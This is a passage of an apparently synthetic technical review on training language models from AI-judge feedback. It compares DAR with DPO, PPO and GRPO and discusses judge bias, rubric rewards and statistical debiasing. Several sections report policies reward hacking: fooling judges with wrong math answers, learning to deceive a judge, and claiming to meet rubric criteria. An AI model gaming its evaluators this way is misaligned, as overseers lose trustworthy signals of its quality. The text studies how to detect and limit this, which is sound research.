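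DAR also worked almost as well with one answer per prompt as with four. A single answer has no group average to subtract, so the policy has to learn from how the answer's score compares with scores on other prompts. This gives scores a practical advantage over choices, which always require at least two answers. Brantley and colleagues, in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025), also use single answers, but they estimate the value of each prompt beforehand from the reference policy's answers, then fit the policy by least squares. In tests on mathematical reasoning, this cut training time by up to half compared with PPO, GRPO and another regression method, but the results don't show how the method would work with AI judges' scores.

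### Training with an AI judge

In the first training experiment, He and colleagues started from Qwen2-7B, fine-tuned separately for summaries, helpfulness and harmlessness, and used Qwen2-72B-Instruct as the judge. DPO, IPO and SLiC used the judge's choices for online training, as in OAIF. PPO, RLOO and DAR used its scores, as did best-of-4 fine-tuning, which trains the policy on the highest-scoring of four answers it generates. Offline DPO used the human choices in the original datasets.

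GPT-4-Turbo then compared each policy's answers with the starting model's on 1,000 test prompts. The table shows the win rate of each method's best saved version, averaged over three training runs, and the average length of its answers in characters.

| Method | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO, human choices | 67.17% (160) | 81.34% (275) | 77.91% (115) |
| Online DPO, AI choices | 78.47% (207) | 89.77% (654) | 83.55% (45) |
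| Online IPO, AI choices | 76.33% (206) | 79.74% (649) | 84.89% (43) |
| Online SLiC, AI choices | 78.29% (207) | 90.86% (667) | 83.99% (44) |
| PPO, AI scores | 65.87% (146) | 72.86% (185) | 82.19% (29) |
| RLOO, AI scores | 80.23% (162) | 88.33% (379) | 84.59% (49) |
| Best-of-4 fine-tuning, AI scores | 98.07% (409) | 88.26% (502) | 84.37% (51) |
| DAR, AI scores | 98.27% (250) | 92.67% (362) | 85.84% (51) |

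DAR had the highest win rate on every task. It led online DPO by 19.8 points on summaries but by only 2.9 on helpfulness and 2.3 on harmlessness.

DAR's formula and fine-grained scores aren't necessary for the large lead on summaries, because best-of-4 fine-tuning did equally well. The two methods are similar in practice, since DAR, with weights of 20, 1, 1 and 0, also mostly trains the model to imitate the best of four answers. However, DAR's summaries were much shorter, and it did better on the other two tasks. He et al. credit the two penalties with preventing the long answers that best-of-4 fine-tuning produced.

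The helpfulness result is more convincing because DAR's answers were little more than half as long as online DPO's. DAR's summaries, however, were about 20% longer than online DPO's and 50% longer than RLOO's. The win rates aren't corrected for length, so some of DAR's lead on summaries could come from it.

On harmlessness, the trained policies gave very short answers. DAR's answers averaged 51 characters, about the length of "I'm sorry, but I can't help you with that request." Many may have been refusals, which would raise the win rate without making the assistant more useful.

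### Scores, choices and the training algorithm

Comparing RLOO with online DPO helps separate the effect of scores from the effect of DAR itself. Both learned from the same judge on fresh answers, but RLOO used scores and online DPO used choices. RLOO was ahead by 1.8 points on summaries and 1.0 on harmlessness, but behind by 1.4 on helpfulness. Scores therefore gave no clear advantage with an ordinary reinforcement learning method, so DAR's lead probably comes more from how it trains the policy than from the form of the labels.

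The set-up may also have disadvantaged the methods that learned from choices. He and colleagues again used the judge's written verdict instead of OAIF's averaged probabilities. If they showed the judge each pair in only one order, position bias would have made the labels noisier. On summaries, this judge agreed with human labels 58% of the time when the preferred answer came first and 85% when it came second.

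The methods were also tuned unevenly. According to the 2026 paper, the team tried four values of $\beta$ and five of $\alpha$ for DAR, but took the settings for online DPO, IPO and SLiC from the OAIF study, which had used different models. Such settings can affect results a great deal. IPO's win rate on helpfulness rose from 79.74% to 88.17% between the two papers, whose stated penalties for IPO are 0.1 and 1.0.

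These differences also affect the claim that methods using AI scores needed three to five times fewer annotations than methods using AI choices. He et al. took this as evidence that scores are more informative. But DAR, RLOO and best-of-4 fine-tuning used twice the learning rate of the methods that learned from choices, and PPO used six times that rate. A higher learning rate could by itself make a method improve faster. The 2026 paper makes the smaller claim that DAR needed half as many annotations as the methods that learned from choices.

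The saving also depends on what counts as an annotation. The 2026 paper reports how many passes each method made through the prompts, so readers can calculate how many answers and judge queries each method used per prompt over a full run.

| | Summaries, DAR | Summaries, online DPO | Dialogue, DAR | Dialogue, online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes through the prompts | 1 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Answers written per prompt | 4 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
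| Judge queries, one order | 4 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Judge queries, both orders | 4 | 10 | 8 | 10 |

DAR made between 2.5 and 5 times fewer passes than online DPO, but it needs four scores per prompt on each pass, while online DPO needs one choice. On the dialogue tasks, a full DAR run used only 20% fewer queries than online DPO with each pair judged in both orders, and 60% more than online DPO with each pair judged in one order. These are totals for complete runs, and either method may have reached its best result earlier.

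DAR took about as much computing time as its closest competitors. He et al. measured 12.54 minutes per batch on two GPUs for DAR, 12.69 for RLOO, 12.85 for GRPO and 14.10 for PPO. DAR's loss is simpler to implement, but generating and judging the answers takes the same amount of computation whichever loss is used.

### A weak PPO baseline and an AI evaluator

PPO's results in the 2025 paper were worse than offline DPO's on two of the three tasks, and on summaries they varied by more than five points between runs. He et al. acknowledged that PPO was very sensitive to its settings, which they had tuned only on helpfulness. PPO also needed an extra penalty to make it finish its answers. They suggested giving PPO a separate network to estimate expected rewards, and cited other work in which PPO had performed well.

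For the 2026 paper they added such a network and retuned PPO, which raised its win rates by 7.0 points on summaries, 7.8 on helpfulness and 0.8 on harmlessness. Because better engineering improved PPO this much, DAR's lead over the original PPO baseline is weak evidence of how the two algorithms compare.

The revised experiment also included GRPO. A second run used different models throughout: Qwen2.5-7B as the policy, Qwen3-32B as the judge and GPT-5.1 as the evaluator. Each cell below gives the win rates for summaries, helpfulness and harmlessness, in that order.

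| Method | Original models, retuned | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 72.87% / 80.61% / 82.94% | 60.70% / 61.73% / 72.50% |
| RLOO | 77.59% / 87.98% / 85.00% | 68.80% / 84.52% / 76.63% |
| GRPO | 83.03% / 86.93% / 85.50% | 68.27% / 77.72% / 79.63% |
| DAR | 98.27% / 93.16% / 85.84% | 80.07% / 86.46% / 81.28% |

With the original models, DAR's average lead over GRPO was 7.27 points. Summarization accounts for 70% of that lead, and the 0.34-point lead on harmlessness is within the margin of error. The 2026 table of these results omits best-of-4 fine-tuning, which would have been DAR's strongest competitor. In the 2025 paper, best-of-4 fine-tuning has an average win rate of 90.2%, compared with 85.2% for GRPO.

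DAR also came first on every task with the newer models, so its success doesn't depend on one judge or one evaluator. It led the best alternative by 11.3 points on summaries and by less than 2 on each of the other tasks. No policy in this run was trained on AI choices, so the run can't show whether scores are more useful than choices with a newer judge. The replication was also done by the same team, so it isn't independent.

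Neither paper used human raters to compare the policies' answers. As in the OAIF study, the evaluator was a different model from the judge, but different AI judges can share a bias toward length or a certain tone. The human ratings in the OAIF study are therefore stronger evidence. The evaluator also received the same preference prompts as the judge, including the contradictory one about harm, so the harmlessness results are the hardest to interpret.

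Comparing every policy with the same weak starting model can also exaggerate the differences between them. On helpfulness, a modified version of PPO beat the starting model 88.40% of the time and ordinary PPO beat it 80.87% of the time. In one of the few direct comparisons between policies, the modified version beat ordinary PPO only 58.52% of the time. DAR's lead over online DPO on helpfulness was less than half as large as the modified version's lead over ordinary PPO.

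### Do the two penalties explain the results?

To test DAR's central idea separately from its loss, He and colleagues added a penalty to PPO for moving away from the current policy. This modified PPO achieved the 88.40% win rate over the starting model without PPO's usual clipping, and 90.37% with clipping.

However, the modified versions also used three times the learning rate of ordinary PPO, one pass over each batch instead of four, and a weaker reference penalty. In the version that did best, the current policy's share of the total penalty was only 0.001 out of 0.01, which is unlikely to have caused most of the improvement.

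Another test kept both penalties but replaced DAR's weighted imitation with an ordinary policy gradient. Training became unstable and the reward collapsed, whereas DAR improved steadily. This suggests that weighted imitation is important to the method, though the policy gradient used settings chosen for DAR and might have done better with settings of its own.

The team also plotted reward against KL divergence. DAR's highest rewards exceeded those of the other methods on summaries and helpfulness. DAR also appeared to reach higher rewards with less divergence, but the plots can't establish this because they measured divergence differently for DAR. The other methods' figures were the divergence from the starting model, while DAR's was a blend that gave a 90% share to the current policy, which changes during training. If an update barely changes the policy, the blended figure is only about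 a tenth of DAR's actual divergence from the starting model.

### A reward model trained on human preferences

In the second experiment, He and colleagues replaced the AI judge with a 70-billion-parameter reward model that others had trained on human preferences. The prompts came from HelpSteer2, a dataset about helpful answers, and the policy was Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions. They evaluated the results with MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn conversations covering eight areas, including writing, reasoning, mathematics and coding. GPT-4 graded the responses out of 10.

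The 2026 paper repeats the experiment with different training settings and a second MT-Bench judge. It adds length-corrected win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model | MT-Bench, 2025 | MT-Bench, 2026 (GPT-4) | MT-Bench, 2026 (GPT-4-Turbo) | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.400 | 8.334 | 7.769 | – |
| Best-of-4 fine-tuning | 8.415 ± 0.019 | 8.378 | 7.838 | 49.80% |
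| RLOO | 8.502 ± 0.076 | 8.409 | 7.893 | 52.25% |
| GRPO | – | 8.425 | 7.856 | 50.50% |
| DAR | 8.526 ± 0.066 | 8.538 | 7.931 | 54.17% |

In the 2025 results, DAR scored 0.024 points higher than RLOO, a lead of about a third of the uncertainty in either score. The paper lists DAR's score as 8.526 in its table but 8.572 in its text, though even the higher figure is less than 0.076 above RLOO's. The starting model's GPT-4 grade, another check on the noise, differs by 0.066 between the two papers, although no training had taken place.

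The 2026 results favour DAR more clearly, but the gains are small. Its MT-Bench lead over the next best method was 0.113 points with GPT-4 as the judge and 0.038 with GPT-4-Turbo, and these scores have no error bars. The best evidence comes from AlpacaEval 2, where DAR beat the starting model 54.17% of the time, 1.9 points more than RLOO did, with reported standard errors of about 0.2 points. DAR's answers were slightly shorter than the starting model's.

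In this later run, the team raised $\beta$ to 0.5, so the weights reflected differences in reward more closely. At that setting, an answer reaches the cap only if its standardised advantage is at least about 1.5, which 7% of answers would exceed if advantages followed a bell curve. The four answers in the worked example would get weights of about 17, 1, 1 and 0.06. We can't attribute the larger lead to this change, because the learning rate, batch size and reference penalty also changed.

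Best-of-4 fine-tuning barely improved on the starting model in either version, although it had worked well on summaries. He et al. concluded that regularisation is especially important when the training data covers only part of what a benchmark tests. They recommend a larger $\alpha$ when the starting model is already close to the desired one, and a larger $\beta$ when the data or the reward model is unreliable.

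### What the comparisons can settle

He and colleagues describe DAR as outperforming "online RLHF baselines", but in the first experiment those baselines learned from an AI judge's scores. The second experiment uses a reward derived from human preferences but includes no policy trained with OAIF. The table shows how DAR differs from the main alternatives.

| Compared with DAR | Source of labels | Form of labels | Freshness | Algorithm |
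|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | Different | Different | Different | Different |
| Online DPO, as in OAIF | Same | Different | Same | Different |
| PPO, RLOO and GRPO, with AI scores | Same | Same | Same | Different |
| RLOO and GRPO, with the reward model | Same | Same | Same | Different |

Every comparison changes the training algorithm, and the last two rows change nothing else. The experiments are therefore best suited to showing that DAR is a good way to train on scores. They don't compare human and AI labels under one algorithm, which would require using DAR to train the same starting policy twice on the same prompts, once with the AI judge's scores and once with the human-trained reward model's. The team had both sources of scores but used them with different prompts and starting models.

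Two further runs would show whether the scores themselves help. In one, online DPO would train on preferences derived from the judge's scores, with the higher-scoring answer as the winner. It would then get any gain in accuracy from scoring, but no information about the size of the score differences. In the other, DAR would learn only whether each answer scored above, at or below the average for its prompt. The calculated weights suggest that, at a $\beta$ of 0.05, this version would perform about as well as the original.

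## What happens when a model trains against a judge's errors

Whether an AI judge scores answers or chooses between them, training makes the model more likely to give the answers the judge favours, including those it favours by mistake. The rate at which a judge agrees with humans doesn't show whether its mistakes follow a pattern. In several experiments from 2026, judges that looked accurate before training later gave high scores to poor answers. Scoring answers against explicit criteria, a popular remedy, has the same weakness.

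### Two labellers who are each right 75% of the time

Suppose half of a policy's answers end with a bulleted summary that doesn't affect their quality, and two labellers compare pairs of these answers. The noisy labeller picks the better answer 75% of the time and makes mistakes at random. The biased labeller picks the answer with the summary when only one has it, and otherwise picks the better answer. Half of the pairs contain exactly one summary, and the biased labeller is right on half of those by chance, so it is also right 75% of the time overall.

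| | Noisy labeller | Biased labeller |
|---|---|---|
| How often the better answer wins | 75% | 75% |
| How often an answer with a summary wins | 50% | 75% |

On average, both labellers push the policy equally hard towards better answers, but the biased one also pushes it just as hard towards summaries. Collecting more labels corrects the noise but not the bias. If each labeller judged the same pair 11 times, the noisy one's majority verdict would be right about 97% of the time, but the biased one would repeat any mistake all 11 times.

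Agreement can even rise as the policy learns to exploit the bias. If a share $f$ of its answers have a summary, the biased labeller is right on $1 - f(1-f)$ of pairs. That is 75% when $f$ is 0.5, but 91% once training has raised $f$ to 0.9, because both answers in most pairs then have a summary and the bias doesn't affect the choice. A team that measured agreement on the policy's latest answers would think the labeller had improved. Summaries do little harm, and the bias stops affecting training once every answer has one, but a bias toward length or confidence has no such limit because the policy can always write a longer or more confident answer.

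*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as a sum of three parts:

$$r_{\text{judge}}(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + B(y) + \varepsilon$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real quality of the answer, $B$ is the combined effect of the judge's biases and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. Over many answers the noise averages out, but the bias remains. The best policy under a KL penalty is then

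$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + B(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

One undeserved point from the judge multiplies an answer's odds by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 7.4 when $\beta$ is 0.5 and about 22,000 when it is 0.1. A stronger penalty, meaning a larger $\beta$, limits this effect and real improvement equally.

In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) compared random and consistent errors in a simpler setting. They fitted a model that combined the scores of ten AI judges to predict ratings from a language model playing 14 different characters. Without added errors, the fitted model explained about 57% of the variation in ratings. It still explained more than 50% when 30% of the characters made random errors, but less than 40% when half of them were consistently too generous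 or harsh or avoided extreme ratings. The comparison is rough because the shares of bad raters differ, and the experiment did not train a policy.

### Wrong solutions that look right

Mathematics problems have known answers, so researchers can tell exactly when a judge is wrong. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) used GRPO to train two small Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics problems for 150 to 250 steps, with no KL penalty. The judge received the problem and the policy's solution but not the correct answer. The reward depended on how strongly the judge favoured "Yes" over "No" when asked whether the solution was correct.

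The table shows results for the 0.5-billion-parameter policy on 200 new problems. Initial accuracy is the chance that a correct solution from the untrained policy scores higher than a wrong one.

| Judge | Initial accuracy | Solutions accepted, start → step 150 | Solutions correct, start → step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
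| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.829 | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.759 | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |

Every judge accepted more solutions after training, but none of the policies solved more problems. This is reward hacking, which means raising the reward without improving the answers. In one case, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the Qwen2.5-7B judge accepted the solution.

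More accurate judges were generally harder to fool, but initial accuracy didn't fully predict how often a judge would be fooled later in training. The Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B judges had similar accuracy, and each accepted 27% or 28% of wrong solutions at the start. In steps 101 to 150, they accepted 86%, 76% and 89% of wrong solutions, respectively.

To check whether the training recipe was at fault, Wang replaced the judge with a reward for correct answers. The larger policy then solved 5.4 percentage points more problems (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6). The smaller policy showed no clear gain even with this perfect reward, so the judges can't be the reason it failed to improve. The judges probably did cause its large losses, since it ended at 32% with the correct-answer reward.

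### Similar agreement, different results

Open-ended questions have no answer key, so researchers usually check the policy with a stronger judge. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the stronger judge. They fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models as judges to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9, then trained Llama and Qwen policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters against these smaller judges for up to 1,200 steps. Some of the smaller judges gave only a score, while others reasoned first.

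| Training judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Result of training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, score only | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| Qwen3-14B, score only, with written criteria | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning without examples from gpt-oss-120b | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning learned from gpt-oss-120b | 89.3 | High scores from both judges |

Agreement here is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance and 100 for perfect agreement. Most policies trained against a score-only judge eventually got the highest possible score from it, while the scores gpt-oss-120b gave them rose and then fell. Neither larger judges nor a KL penalty prevented the fall, though larger judges delayed it.

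The answers behind the last row's apparent success were often useless. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 answers from one Llama policy and found that it had learned to deceive the judge instead of doing what the user asked. After they rewrote gpt-oss-120b's instructions to warn against the trick, it still gave the policy high scores. The policy also scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, where GPT-4.1 was the judge, above Gemini 2.5's 85.2%. An independent judge can therefore miss reward hacking that a person would notice by reading a few answers.

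Accuracy on a fixed benchmark can mislead in simpler ways too. In early experiments for *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a reward model scored higher than the AI judge on RewardBench 2, but models trained on its labels did worse than models trained on the judge's. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) found that preference labels can also pass a judge's own traits to the trained model.

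### Length and model family

AI judges often favour longer answers and answers from their own model family. Song lists the usual remedies of correcting scores for length and using a judge from a different family. Both are sensible, but recent results suggest that neither makes a judge safe to train against.

Liu and colleagues trained another Llama policy against a judge that chose between answers, and it also learned to give deceptive answers. On Arena-Hard, the policy beat the comparison models more than 95% of the time. Most of its advantage remained after a correction for style, which covers length and formatting, with scores of 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. Length also mattered little in one of Wang's experiments, where wrong solutions that fooled the judge averaged 186 tokens and the others 183.

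Late in training, the smaller of Wang's Qwen policies got 47% of its wrong solutions past the Qwen2.5-7B judge, compared with 76% for Llama-3.1-8B and 89% for OLMo-2-7B. A bias towards its own model family should have made the Qwen judge easier to fool, but it was more accurate than the others from the start, which may have outweighed any such bias. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, policies trained against Qwen judges also fooled two OpenAI models. The Qwen judges had learned from one of these models, gpt-oss-120b, and may have picked up some of the same weaknesses.

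### Human labels have patterns too

People also share biases that a policy can exploit. The evaluators in Lee and colleagues' study preferred longer summaries, and Ziegler and colleagues' labellers rewarded a policy for copying sentences. Averaging over many people removes one person's biases, but not those they all share. With a single AI judge, even individual biases remain, because they affect every label.

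A reward model trained on human labels adds errors of its own, and the policy in Anthropic's 2022 experiments appeared to exploit them. Over-optimisation is therefore not unique to AI judges. The experiments by Wang and by Liu and colleagues did not include a policy trained on human labels, so they can't show whether an AI judge fails sooner.

*RLTHF* (2025) compares human and AI labels, but only with offline DPO and without following the results over time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged policies trained on each kind of label against the SFT model. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the policy trained on human labels did clearly better, winning 55.7% of the time, while the one trained on GPT-4o's labels won 49.2%. On Reddit summaries, the win rates were almost equal, at 60.2% and 59.2%.

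### AI preferences and real votes

In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) compared AI preferences with votes on public websites, which come from far more people than any labelling project can hire. They collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions from Reddit, Quora and the Chinese site Zhihu. Popular questions attract more votes, so they ranked each answer only against other answers to the same question and sorted the answers into four levels of engagement.

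AI judges were poor at predicting these levels. The average rank correlation, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, ranged from −0.127 for ChatGPT to 0.182 for Claude. A simple predictor trained on real votes reached 0.359, using scores for each answer's logic, emotional appeal and expression that a language model had helped to produce. Language models can apparently recognise features that correlate with votes, even if a prompted judge doesn't weight them correctly.

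The team also asked language models to write answers for each level of engagement. For the higher levels, the models added more claims, evidence and step-by-step explanation. Real votes were more closely associated with emotional appeal and memorable phrasing, and slightly negatively associated with explicit reasoning. Scores from a predictor trained on the AI answers correlated at 0.947 with the intended level of other AI answers, but at −0.073 with the engagement real answers received.

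These associations don't show what causes people to vote. An early answer may collect more votes because more people see it. Engagement is also a different target from quality. A joke can be popular without answering the question, and someone asking about a drug dose needs the correct number even if nobody upvotes it.

People's choices depended on the question they were asked. When 100 annotators compared ordinary AI answers with real ones, they said they would like or endorse the AI answer over the real one in 60.4% of 134 pairs (95% interval 52% to 68%), but they thought the real answer looked more human in 93.3% of pairs. A judge that values explicit reasoning may therefore predict votes badly but still agree with people who compare two answers side by side. Replacing the judge with vote counts would just give the policy different biases to exploit.

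### Turning criteria into a reward

The main response to vague and biased judgements is to tell the judge exactly what to look for. A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt, each with a weight. A judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and a formula combines the decisions. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give this version:

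$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

The weight of criterion $k$ is $w_k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge says the criterion holds and 0 otherwise. Faults have negative weights, so an answer earns credit by avoiding them. Suppose a rubric for a question about fever has three criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says when to see a doctor | 5 | Yes | Yes |
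| Recommends drinking fluids | 3 | No | Yes |
| Recommends antibiotics without a diagnosis | −4 | No | Yes |
| Reward | | 9/12 = 0.75 | 8/12 = 0.67 |

The first answer gets the higher reward because the fault it avoids outweighs the missing advice about fluids. It is easier to see why it won than it would be with a single overall grade.

Rubrics as Rewards (Gunjal et al., 2025) uses scores of this kind directly as rewards for GRPO on medical and scientific questions. Checklist feedback (Viswanathan et al., 2025) does something similar with a checklist for each instruction. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) notes that recent work has reported strong gains from rubric rewards.

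The judge can also rate from 0 to 10 how well an answer meets each criterion. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared these ratings with true-or-false verdicts for training policies of about 1.5 billion parameters. Ratings produced the better policy in 10 of 16 comparisons, and in 7 of 8 when the judge was gpt-oss-20b. Yet with that judge, ratings were less accurate than verdicts in all four settings tested.

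The likely reason is that ratings produce fewer ties. GRPO gets no training signal from a prompt when all the answers to it get the same reward, so a slightly less accurate judge can be more useful if it distinguishes more answers. However, most of the gains were small, and a shared bias may have contributed to them because the evaluator, gpt-oss-120b, came from the same family as gpt-oss-20b.

### How policies exploit a rubric

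Yang and colleagues ran 600 steps of rubric training on Qwen3-8B, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded the model's answers on a separate benchmark. On medical questions, the two scores rose together at first, but Claude's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's kept climbing to 72%. On science questions, Claude's score peaked near step 200 and had fallen 21.5 points by step 600.

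A judge that is always too generous or too strict would shift the whole curve up or down, which wouldn't explain why Claude's score fell while GPT-4o-mini's rose. Claude's mistakes could have changed as the policy's answers did, but Yang and colleagues also found that the answers had become more uniform and template-like, which suggests that the policy had found shortcuts.

Mahmoud and colleagues studied which criteria such a policy learns to satisfy. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with either GPT-4o-mini or gpt-oss-120b as the judge, and used GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as an independent panel. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and wrongly gave credit on only 10.3%.

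The model quickly learned to exploit those weak spots. The team compared checkpoints 25 steps apart and picked out the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly marked as met. All three panel members rejected 39% of these judgments early in medical training and 65% by the end. On science questions, the share rose from 63% to 75%. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% in both subjects, with no upward trend.

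The difference also appeared on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The policy trained with gpt-oss-120b kept improving and reached 0.316.

The wrongly credited answers failed in three main ways, each about equally common. Some met only part of a criterion, such as naming a drug when the criterion also asked for the dose. Others only implied what the criterion required, and others discussed the right topic without making the required point. The stronger judge made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, but about a seventh as often.

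A policy can also simply claim that its answer meets the criteria. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), answers had an average rubric score of 0.83. When a language model regraded them with instructions to ignore such claims and quote supporting text, the average fell to 0.42. At one checkpoint, the original grading had given all eight answers full marks for 41.2% of prompts, so the scores could no longer be used to rank those answers.

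Human evaluations of such training are rare. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) includes a small blind test of a policy trained with separate reward instructions for each prompt. Non-expert annotators preferred the trained policy in 50.7% of comparisons and the base model in 8.7%. Four AI judges, by majority vote, preferred the trained policy in 63.3% and the base model in 13.3%. People declared more ties, but excluding ties, they chose the trained policy about 85% of the time and the AI judges chose it about 83% of the time. A policy can therefore make gains that people recognise, although one test of a finished model doesn't show what longer training would have done.

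### Slowing the decline and knowing when to stop

Yang and colleagues dropped random criteria from each rubric at every training step to make shortcuts less reliable. They dropped the same ones for all answers to a prompt. The table shows Claude's scores for Qwen3-8B with about half of the criteria dropped.

| | Best score | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% |
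| Medical, half dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science, half dropped | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropping criteria helped mainly after the peak. On science questions, the score still fell 16.4 points by step 600, so the method slowed reward hacking but did not stop it. Stopping training near step 200 would have preserved more quality than dropping criteria did.

The difficulty is knowing when to stop. In all four main runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the training judge's score was highest at or near the last checkpoint, so it gave no warning. An independent panel can give one but is expensive to run. They therefore proposed a measure that needs only the policy itself:

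$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,C)}\left[\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,C)}{|y|}\right]$$

The policy first answers prompt $x$ with the rubric $C$ in view. The measure then compares the answer's probability with and without the rubric, averaged over the answer's $|y|$ tokens. It moves towards zero as the policy learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric. In every run, the measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, and the correlation between the two was between 0.91 and 0.97.

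This measure can't reveal faults in the rubric. Even with gpt-oss-120b as the training judge, strong judges that used the rubric preferred the trained policy, while strong judges that didn't use it preferred the base model. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. The rubrics mostly rewarded including particular points, so an answer could score higher by adding claims, even if some were wrong.

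Developers can add criteria that penalise known faults, but writing them takes extra work, as Yang and colleagues point out.

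## Combining a few human judgements with many AI judgements

Even when people can't label every batch, a small number of human judgements can expose an AI judge's biases. A team can use them to measure the judge's average error and subtract it. It can also use an expert's written comments to improve the judge during training, or ask people to judge only the pairs that the AI judge probably got wrong. Researchers have tested all three approaches, though mostly with language models or altered labels in place of people.

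### Measuring the judge's error and subtracting it

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, describe the two kinds of labeller with two functions:

$$g(y_1,y_2\mid x) = P_{\text{human}}(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x), \qquad \tilde g(y_1,y_2\mid x) = P_{\text{AI}}(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x)$$

The judge is biased wherever $\tilde g$ differs from $g$. To measure the bias, a team needs a small set of pairs that both people and the judge have labelled.

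Suppose the judge labels 50,000 pairs and picks the longer answer in 70% of them. On another 1,000 pairs of the same kind, the judge again picks the longer answer 70% of the time, but people pick it only 55% of the time. Subtracting this 15-point error from the judge's 70% on the large set gives an estimate that people would pick the longer answer in 55% of those pairs.

The 1,000 human labels alone would have given 55%, so the judge's labels are useful only if they make the estimate more precise. If the judge and people disagree on just 15% of pairs, always because the judge chose the longer answer, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 1.1 points, compared with 1.6 for the human labels alone. Matching that precision without the judge would take about 1,900 human labels. If they disagree on 40% of pairs, with mistakes in both directions, the standard error rises to 2.0 points, which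 is worse than using the human labels alone. In this example, the judge's labels start to help at about 73% agreement, which is roughly how often InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other.

Xia and colleagues apply the same subtraction to the DPO loss. Their method, debiased DPO (DDPO), minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\in\text{AI set}} \ell(\hat Z_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in\text{human set}} w_i\big[\ell(\hat Z_i) - \ell(Z_i)\big]$$

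Here $\ell$ is the DPO loss on one pair, $\hat Z_i$ is the judge's label, $Z_i$ is the human label, and $N$ and $n$ are the sizes of the two sets. The weight $w_i$ is 1 if both sets contain the same kinds of answers. In the length example, ordinary DPO on the judge's labels would train towards a margin of $\beta m = \log(0.70/0.30) = 0.85$ in favour of longer answers. The correction lowers that target to $\log(0.55/0.45) = 0.20$.

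These targets assume that the policy treats similar pairs alike. On a single pair where the two labels differ, the term in brackets equals $\beta m$, where $m$ is the margin in favour of the answer people chose. Subtracting it pushes the policy towards that answer with constant force, so a policy that memorised the human-labelled pairs could widen these margins without limit.

### When the policy leaves the human sample behind

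Suppose the human-labelled answers came from the SFT model, and the policy has since learned to write much longer ones. The judge still picks the longer answer 70% of the time, but people find it tedious and pick it only 35% of the time. The correction subtracts the old 15-point gap and gives 55%, which is 20 points too high. The judge's labels don't reveal this error, because the judge picks longer answers as often as before.

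The weights in DDPO are meant to handle such differences:

$$w = \frac{\pi_A(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_H(y_1\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_A(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_H(y_2\mid x)}$$

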